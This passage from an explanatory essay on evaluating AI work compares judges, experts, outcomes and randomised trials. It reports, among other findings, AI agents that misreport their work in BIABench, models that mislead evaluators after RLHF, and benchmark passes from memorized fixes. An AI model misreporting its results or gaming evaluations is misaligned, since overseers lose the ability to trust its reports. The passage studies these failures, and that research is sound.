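More expert labels would only confirm the 93%. With 10,000 labels, the margin of error would be half a point, and prediction-powered inference would change nothing because the judge's average already matches the expert's. Following up 100 randomly chosen outputs to see whether they succeeded would be far more useful. If 80 of them had, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 71% to 87%, which excludes 93%.

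Repeated approval is misleading for the same reason. Suppose reviewers pass 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, and a label starts with a 50% chance of being correct. After five independent passes, that chance rises to 99.6%. But if a shared bias makes reviewers pass this kind of wrong label 90% of the time too, five passes leave the chance at 50%. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove that a method that assumes independent judgements can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also work out when it helps to have someone label the output from scratch instead of approving the existing label.

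*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared the errors of people and AI models on 999 images in a test of spotting synthetic legal evidence. Whether one model was right correlated strongly with whether another was (0.66 to 0.84), but the correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34.

In the worked example, the correlation between the judge's errors and the expert's is 0.86, so the example resembles two AI models more than a model and a person. With the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.3, both would be wrong on about 71 outputs instead of 150. They would also disagree on about 200 outputs, and these disagreements would alert the evaluator. The lower correlation is a good reason to use experts and not just a second model, especially since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

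But the images contained everything needed to judge them. An expert lacks that advantage when an output fails for a reason that isn't on the page, such as a pharmacy not stocking the recommended drug. Experts and models may also have learned the same mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that models trained on medical writing may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians, and recommends measuring how much their errors overlap on the same cases. Prompting is unlikely to remove this overlap. In forecasting tasks, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts that asked models to correct human errors, argue the opposite view or use different information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation between human and model errors into a negative one.

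Training can add to the shared errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. On one question-answering task, people's error rate in evaluating the answers rose from 42.9% before this training to 58.5% after it. The model had become more convincing but no more accurate. The models in the study are old, but training on human approval can still reward answers that are convincing and wrong.

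A whole profession can also be wrong. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, identified 396 medical reversals, cases in which a trial contradicted an established practice. We can't estimate from this count how often experts are wrong, because researchers tend to test the doubtful beliefs. But doctors had been using these practices, so more opinions from the same doctors would probably have supported the practices.

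### From the output to the result

A correct output has no effect until somebody reads, understands, trusts and acts on it. Suppose 90% of users read a sound warning, 80% of those understand it, 70% of those believe it and 80% of those act. The warning then changes what only about 40% of users do. A reviewer can confirm that the warning is sound but can only guess at these percentages.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

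| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Condition comes up in a person's conversation with the model | 66% to 73% |
| Person names it in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with AI. The groups did not differ reliably in their decisions about what to do.

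The first loss came mostly from people leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's opening message gave only part of the information needed, and only seven of these people added symptoms later. The second loss came from choosing among the model's suggestions. The model mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 39% were correct, hardly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

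Tests without human users did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a topic on which fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. When Bean and colleagues replaced the users with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with real people's results. Newer models may ask better questions. The study also did not measure a real outcome, since nobody was ill and doctors had written the answer key. But it reached the opposite conclusion from the one a review of the model's answers would have reached, because it measured how well people did after receiving the advice.

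### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that a trial uses in place of the result patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival.

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the result. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for its effect on the true endpoint. The main condition is that once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the result. Prentice wrote this in terms of failure rates over time. For a single yes/no result, it is

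P(result | surrogate, treatment) = P(result | surrogate).

The surrogate must also predict the result, and the treatment's effects on it must not cancel out. For AI, the condition means that two outputs with the same score should be equally likely to succeed, whichever system produced them.

A surrogate can be valid for one comparison but not for another. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a judge that scores factual accuracy might be good enough for comparing two ways of retrieving facts, but not for comparing two ways of explaining those facts to patients.

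When the condition fails, a change can improve the surrogate but worsen the outcome. For example, a developer might make a tool's medical advice more complete, but fewer patients follow it because it is longer.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that the judge rates complete | 70% | 90% |
| Recovery after complete advice | 80% | 72% |
| Recovery after incomplete advice | 60% | 50% |
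| Recovery overall | 74% | 70% |

With both the old and new versions, patients who get complete advice do better than those who don't. The new version gives complete advice more often, yet fewer of its patients recover, a result statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment was already working by that measure. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* gives another example, in which fluoride treatment made bones denser but increased fractures.

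Prentice's condition is hard to verify, and researchers now usually check whether effects on the surrogate predicted effects on the result in past trials. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, contrast this with predicting how individual patients will do. In some breast cancers, doctors give drugs before surgery and then check for remaining tumour. Patients with none left had relapses and other bad events at less than half the rate of the other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no tumour left explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on those events.

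Buyse and colleagues give three reasons for such a gap that also apply to AI. A treatment can affect the result by another route, as the longer advice did. Something else can also drive both measurements. For example, easy questions tend to get good scores and good results, even if raising a score does nothing to improve the result. Finally, people react to the surrogate. Doctors may give more aggressive treatment to patients with remaining tumour, and a clinician may rewrite an AI note that looks poor. These reactions weaken the link between the surrogate and the final result.

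Some surrogates do predict the outcome they stand in for. For one type of early breast cancer, treatment effects on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Measuring survival without relapse instead could cut the wait for results from about 13 years to six. But a surrogate can become less reliable over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the equivalent figure fell from 98% in an early analysis to 46% in a later one, after doctors had more treatments to offer once the disease progressed.

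*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI products. A developer who wants to release a change based on a judge's score needs a record of similar past changes, showing how the score moved and what happened when randomly chosen users got the new version. In an invented example about a support chatbot, effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in effects on solved problems. If the developer accepts at most a 10% risk of a wrong decision, they can decide only about 20% of changes from the score alone and still need to test the rest with users.

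Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. Changes in GPT-4o-mini's rating of how informative a headline was explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. This was a harsh test, since informative headlines don't necessarily attract clicks, but a developer could easily write a sensible-looking rubric with the same flaw.

### Where outcomes mislead

Suppose 80% of patients recover after following an AI system's advice. If 85% would have recovered without it, the advice did harm. Detecting this requires a comparison group, preferably assigned at random, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

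Comparison matters even more when the output is a warning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a program that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the pressure may never fall, and the correct warning then looks like a false alarm. Conversely, if a program predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient's death makes the prediction look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a program can cause harm in this way and still stay accurate after deployment. Checking predictions against raw outcomes would favour the harmful program over the useful one, but comparing patients treated with and without each program would not.

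Detecting a change in a rare outcome requires a large study. Suppose failures affect 2% of patients and a tool prevents a quarter of them. A trial would need about 10,800 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If experts instead count treatment errors, and the tool reduces these from 20% of visits to 15%, about 900 visits per group are enough. An outcome study that finds no difference may therefore have been too small to detect one.

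The recorded outcome can also be the wrong one. A support chatbot might get credit for solving a problem whenever the customer doesn't return within seven days, even if the customer gave up. A serious outcome may appear only after the developer has replaced the system, so someone must judge whether the result applies to the new one. It is also easy to apply outcome evidence too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the heart-rhythm trial's findings to kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied.

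Measuring outcomes often requires expert judgement too. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts had to decide which events counted as treatment failures. But an adjudicator's job is easier than a reviewer's because it involves classifying something that has happened instead of predicting it. Blinded adjudicators are also unlikely to make mistakes that favour one group.

### Good decisions and good results

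One good result does not show that a decision was sound. In an experiment in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read about a physician who chose an operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. They rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same facts in both cases. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

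Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be informative if the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or if it changes the estimated odds for similar future decisions. Both conditions are common with AI, because evaluators seldom know a system's true success rate and the system makes the same kind of decision many times.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be good, succeeding 92% of the time, or poor, succeeding 80% of the time. One success raises the chance that it is good from 50% to only 53%, while one failure lowers it to 29%. After 100 cases with 92 successes, the chance is 99.6%. The argument for outcomes therefore depends on having many cases. To judge a single decision, a reviewer should look at what was knowable at the time, ideally before learning how it turned out.

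### When nobody can wait for the outcome

When an AI output could cause grave or irreversible harm, somebody has to judge it before anyone uses it. For example, if an AI agent proposes deleting the only copy of a hospital's patient records, the hospital can't test that decision by letting the agent go ahead.

Evidence of safety also accumulates slowly. If no serious harm occurs in *n* uses, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless uses. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, somebody would probably be hurt long before then.

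If an action's potential harm is 1,000 times as large as its benefit, the reviewer should block it when the chance of that harm is more than about 0.1%. Approval by a judge and an expert who read the same text is far too unreliable to meet that standard. In the worked example, 16% of the outputs that both approved later failed. Reviewers need evidence from outside the text, such as the results of running the agent on a copy of the records or having someone try to make it fail.

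Outcomes can still inform these judgements indirectly. Evaluators can study near misses and the system's record on similar actions that people could undo. They can also start with a few users, watch them closely, and decide in advance what would make them stop. The heart-rhythm trial stopped giving patients the two drugs when the excess deaths became clear.

Caution can also do harm, which is hard to see because nobody learns whether a blocked output would have worked. A reviewer who rejects useful warnings about sepsis could cause deaths that never appear in the record of AI failures. Evaluators can look for such mistakes by testing blocked outputs in simulation, or by asking other experts to review some of them without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

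### When an outcome outranks a judgement

An outcome deserves more weight than a judgement if it measures what people care about, or a surrogate that has reliably predicted what they care about for similar changes. The study also needs a fair comparison group and enough cases to distinguish a worthwhile effect from chance. The people lost to follow-up must not be mainly those who did badly, and the system, users and setting should be close to those the decision is about.

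A judgement may be the better guide if the outcome study is inadequate, for example because it is too small to reliably include a rare error. Suppose experts find that 1 in 200 of a tool's dosing recommendations is ten times too high. A trial then compares 50 patients treated using the tool with 50 others and finds no difference in hospital admissions. With one recommendation per patient, there was a 78% chance that none was an overdose, so the trial's result is no reason to doubt the experts.

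## When judged work is put to use: code, research ideas and data analysis

Some tests go further than judging an output but take less effort than following it for months. Evaluators can ask the work's intended users whether they would accept it, have someone carry it out, or compare its result with a known answer. Researchers have tried these tests on computer code, research ideas and the analysis of microscope images.

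### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets a description of a problem and changes the project's code. Automated tests then check whether the agent solved the problem without breaking anything else. Maintainers of such projects may still reject code that passes every test if it is needlessly long or ignores the project's conventions.

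In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgements of AI-written code. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), most of which had already passed the tests. They came from five models, ranging from one from 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a reason. METR did not tell them who had written each change, though they may have recognised some of the AI's work by its style.

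METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model scored 50%.

On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, or 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% with the adjustment.

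METR gives the 24.2-point gap a standard error of 2.7, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 human changes, so the true value could be from about 54% to 80%, and the gap from about 16 to 29 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers turn down good AI code about as often as good human code. Still, the gap appeared in all three projects, at 18, 23 and 43 points.

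Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. The mix of reasons differed between models. GPT-5's code, for example, was much lower in quality than code from Anthropic's models. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so the maintainers were probably not just rejecting changes over minor flaws.

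How capable an agent appears depends heavily on the standard used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that take a person 50 minutes when its solutions were scored by the tests, but when maintainers judged them, it reached that success rate only on problems that take about 8 minutes. These are rough estimates, because the benchmark has few long tasks.

METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The merge decisions were also hypothetical, since nobody was going to run the accepted code, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks.

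The agents are also old. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newer agents might therefore satisfy maintainers more often. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening up to late 2025, but the trend disappeared when METR included only the best model from each period.

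*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) recounts that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 20% in METR's early 2025 trial. METR suggests that the gap makes this result slightly less surprising.

### Tests that reject good code

Automated tests also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers checked each problem and found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

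In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

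The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. But METR looked at some changes that had failed the tests and found valid ones on only one of 27 problems. These results are compatible because OpenAI picked problems that a model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. METR's problems were also not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR's main result assumes that maintainers would reject everything that fails the tests, so if the rate is high, its gap is somewhat too large.

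Models can also pass a test by using memorized material. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, because the projects are public and probably in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required, apparently memorized from the software's release notes.

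OpenAI therefore recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, while experienced engineers found 249. The engineers formed their own view before seeing the AI's analysis. The two reviews differed most over tests that were too loose, which the engineers reported for 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI-led review for 4.1%. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

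The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably come from incomplete solutions that loose tests accept, and others from models guessing or remembering what the tests require. Because faulty tests can raise or lower a score, adding back the points that good solutions lost would not correct it.

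### Real merges and later fixes

Studies of live projects can use real merge decisions instead of asking reviewers whether they would merge a change. Davis (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, examined 1,130 pull requests by AI agents and 1,130 by people, all intended to improve software performance and collected up to June 2026. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's.

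But real reviewers often know that AI wrote the code, and this can affect their decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed all automated checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing when AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. Part of the 19-point difference in merging may therefore reflect distrust rather than worse code.

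Some of that distrust may be justified. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. For example, if 10% of human changes needed fixing, about 15% of the agents' would. The agents may have worked on different kinds of problem, so the comparison doesn't prove that their code was worse for the same job. Still, a later fix is much closer to a real outcome than a maintainer's opinion is, because someone found a fault in code already in the project.

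### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether research ideas that look good on paper lead to good research. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored ideas from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from human experts. All the ideas were new ways to prompt language models, for example to reduce bias or improve their maths.

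For the new study, 43 researchers chose topics they knew, and each received a randomly assigned idea on one of them. They weren't told whether the idea came from a person or the AI. Each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, then wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the experiments, for 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas.

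| | Human, before | Human, after | Change | AI, before | AI, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, erasing the AI ideas' lead. The human ideas finished ahead on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, those differences could easily be due to chance. Some of them become statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews is treated as independent, but reviews of the same paper are not.

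Harsher reviewers in the second round can't explain the result, because they would have marked down both groups. The people working on AI ideas spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours against 113 for the other group, but reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and found that both followed the original ideas about equally closely.

A better explanation is that the first reviewers had to assume the method would work. One of them wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it might not work at all. The later reviewers could see the experimental results. For example, one AI idea for more empathetic replies did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and how much computing the methods needed, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. To save time and money,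 the researchers also used an automated judge in place of the human evaluation planned for six of the AI ideas, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

The final scores were still reviewers' opinions, though informed by results. A disappointing result may have affected their opinion of everything else. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a whole point, although an idea doesn't become less original because an experiment fails. The finished paper may have made it clearer how much the method resembled earlier work, or the drop may reflect the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in judgements of a surgeon's decision. A more direct outcome would be whether other researchers later use the method. Several participants developed their projects into papers and submitted them for publication, but this doesn't show whether the human or the AI ideas were more useful.

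### Later work on research ideas

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models and human researchers. Later studies have had AI agents carry out the ideas, which is much cheaper but makes it harder to tell a bad idea from a bad attempt. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), on a task about training models by reinforcement learning, Claude 4.5 Sonnet turned 84% of its own ideas into experiments that ran, while GPT-5 did so for only 42% of the same ideas. An evaluator who had seen only GPT-5's attempts might have blamed the ideas. *IdeaScientist* (2026) also points out that carrying out an idea gives more direct evidence, but that the result depends on both the idea's quality and the skill of whoever carries it out.

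An agent may also change the idea it is testing. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an automated system refined 40 ideas, ran small experiments on them and wrote reports. While refining them, it shifted ideas on other subjects towards interpretability, a familiar topic in AI research. A report on a changed idea is weak evidence about the original, so Si and colleagues checked every change their researchers proposed.

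AI ideas don't always start with an advantage, either. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared economics research by AI and by people, and found that the AI's work was behind by 2.23 standard deviations on idea quality but by only 0.90 on execution. The pattern Si and colleagues found may be specific to the model they used, or to prompting research, where it is easy to propose something that sounds new.

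Automated judges now match experts at rating untested ideas. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 ideas without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with one another's at 0.57. But Si and colleagues found that scores given before the experiments were mostly only weakly related to scores given afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting before the experiments even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. A judge that matches experts on untested ideas may therefore be no good at choosing ideas that will work.

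### Sound methods and wrong results

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 16 tasks from published biology studies, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria through 800 frames of video. The agents received the raw images and a biologist's request and had to return files with their results.

Each attempt received two scores. The outcome score compares the files with the correct results, usually taken from the original study. The process score covers how the agent worked, including its choice of method, quality checks and documentation. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, assigns the process score using a checklist that experts wrote.

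Across 282 attempts, the process and outcome scores had a correlation of 0.29, which fell to 0.09 when attempts with almost worthless results were excluded. A weak judge might explain the low correlation, so a cell biologist scored 20 attempts with the same checklist, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The biologist's process scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the outcome scores. Five of these attempts had outcome scores below 0.1 out of 1, yet the biologist gave them process scores between 0.74 and 0.82.

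With only 20 attempts, the 95% interval is wide, from −0.48 to 0.31. Even at the top of that range, the process score would account for only about 10% of the variation in outcomes. But the attempts covered all 16 tasks, and outcomes depended heavily on the task. A careful attempt at a very hard task could fail even though a careless attempt at an easy one succeeded. A process score might therefore help to pick the better of two attempts at the same task even if it doesn't predict outcomes across tasks. Only four tasks appeared twice in the sample, which is too few to test this.

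The checklist also did little to separate good attempts from bad ones. The biologist marked the agents as failing only 4% of the critical items, and many of their other failures were for things like a missing scale bar. Even with more weight on the items about method, the correlation with the outcome stayed below 0.1.

The automated judge agreed with the biologist on 87% of the 922 checklist items that both decided, with a kappa of 0.67. It passed 27% of the items that the biologist failed, but failed only 7% of those the biologist passed. Because the biologist passed most items, this came to 68 wrong passes and 48 wrong failures. The judge's overall pass rate was therefore only two points above the biologist's, despite the faults it missed. Among the critical items, it caught four of the eight faults.

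Pan and colleagues describe three attempts that the judge rated as sound but that scored zero or close to it:

- An agent announced that it had measured 1,609 cell nuclei, but its results file contained only 266. The correct number was 2,062. Its results also put the three types of cell in the wrong order.
- Another agent used a standard method to count bright spots inside nuclei. In cells carrying the unmutated form of the protein under study, it found an average of 1.2 per nucleus, where the reference had 36, because it had never checked its detection settings against the images.
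- A third wrote a complete program and ended by saying that the analysis was still running and that it would continue automatically. Nothing was running, and the main results file never appeared.

A simple program could have caught two of these failures by checking that the file existed and that its row count matched the report. The spot-counting error was harder to catch because the report matched the file, so someone had to look at the images again or know the right answer.

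Comparing results with a reference comes close to testing whether an analysis is correct, but it doesn't test whether a biologist would reach a better conclusion by using the analysis. The reference answers also depend partly on judgement. Specialists outlined some of the cells by hand, and the reference count of bright spots came from another program.

### Mistaken verdicts and different questions

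In each field, the closer test brought in something that the first assessment lacked.

| | What was missing at first | What it took to find it | What nobody measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Faults the tests did not cover, and how well the code was written | A maintainer reading the code | Whether the code served its users |
| Research ideas | Whether the method worked | About 100 hours of experiments | Whether other researchers used it |
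| Image analysis | Whether the numbers were right | Comparing the files with a reference | Whether the biology that followed was better |

Some of the first verdicts were wrong. Tests passed some program changes that didn't fix the problem they were meant to fix. Reviewers gave the AI's research ideas an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, which was too optimistic.

Other verdicts were right about a narrower question. A program can work and still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept. A failed experiment does not refute a reviewer who wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked. The biologist may also have been right that the agents worked professionally, but it would be a mistake to take a good process score as a sign that the results are correct.

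This distinction affects what an evaluator should do next. If the tests miss bugs, someone can write better tests, and if untidy code passes them, a maintainer or a judge given the project's conventions can review it. Further opinions on an untested research idea are unlikely to help much, and the money would probably be better spent on a small pilot experiment. A laboratory that wants to know whether an agent can count spots correctly would learn more by testing it on a few images whose spots somebody has already counted than by writing a longer checklist.

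## Randomised trials of AI in real use

To find out whether people do better with an AI than without it, researchers need to compare people who use it with a similar group who don't. Comparing the AI's work with a standard doesn't show this.

A randomised trial assigns the AI tool by chance. Apart from the tool, the groups then differ only by luck, even in things nobody thought to measure, such as how careful each clinician is, and the confidence interval allows for that luck.

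### Choosing what to randomise

Researchers can randomise patients, clinicians, tasks or developers, and each choice has its own difficulty.

| Unit | Example | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Swedish mammography trial | Many independent units | Staff may carry what they learn from the AI over to other patients |
| Clinician | AI Consult trials in Kenya | Each clinician works the same way throughout | Patients of one clinician tend to have similar results |
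| Task | METR's trials with programmers | Each developer serves as their own comparison, so few are needed | Developers choose which tasks to submit |
| Developer | A design METR has considered | Nobody has to switch between methods | People may refuse to join if they could end up without AI |

Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians because a clinician who had used the tool with one patient could not realistically set aside its influence with the next. An earlier study by Korom and colleagues supports this. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. It stayed at 45% to 50% among their colleagues, whose alerts the system recorded but did not display. The clinicians with AI Consult had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes. If the study had randomised patients, they would have applied those lessons to the comparison group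 too, and the tool would have looked less useful.

Colleagues also learn from one another. One clinician who had the tool noticed "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Randomising whole clinics would prevent most of this, but Penda has only 16 clinics.

Randomising clinicians makes each patient less informative. The design effect is the factor by which a trial must grow to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

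where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of only about 0.006. Even so, the 9,347 patients in their main analysis would provide only as much information as about 6,200 patients randomised individually.

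### AI Consult in 2025

The study by Korom and colleagues covered 39,849 visits, with 57 clinicians using AI Consult and 49 working without it. The physicians who rated the records found lower error rates with the tool, and the table lists the reductions.

| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
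| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the differences in diagnosis and treatment could easily have been due to chance. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Penda had also made the tool faster and improved its instructions, so coaching may not explain all the improvement. The result therefore applies to the tool combined with Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it.

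The tool also lengthened the median visit from 13.0 to 16.4 minutes. Ratings of the records don't measure the extra time clinicians spent.

### The 2026 trial

Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinicians to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They lost track of only 90 patients, whereas about 60% of patients in the earlier study did not answer Penda's routine follow-up call.

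Six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with AI for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes. An odds ratio of 1.7 means that if half of the records in the comparison group reached a given rating, about 63% of those in the AI group would. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the physicians may have been partly rating the model's writing.

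The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

Experts also helped determine this outcome. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and two members of the panel judged each reported event, with a third settling disagreements. Some treatment failures, such as a death or a return visit with unresolved symptoms, are mostly matters of fact, while others, such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription, are judgements about the care. The panel did not know which group the clinician was in, but it assessed only reported events, so a missed diagnosis would probably not count if the patient felt fine.

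### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The raw odds of failure were slightly higher with AI than without it (odds ratio 1.08), but the adjusted odds were lower with AI. The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the other, while the Pipeline clinic accounted for 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at the clinics that saw a larger share of the AI group than of the other group, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

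The table shows how this can reverse a result, using two invented clinics.

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

Failures are a quarter less common with AI at each clinic but more common with AI overall, because most patients in the AI group went to the clinic with the higher failure rate.

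Something similar probably happened in Kenya. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Adjusting for differences between clinicians may also have mattered, because a few busy clinicians with many failures can strongly affect the raw totals, and the model reduces their influence.

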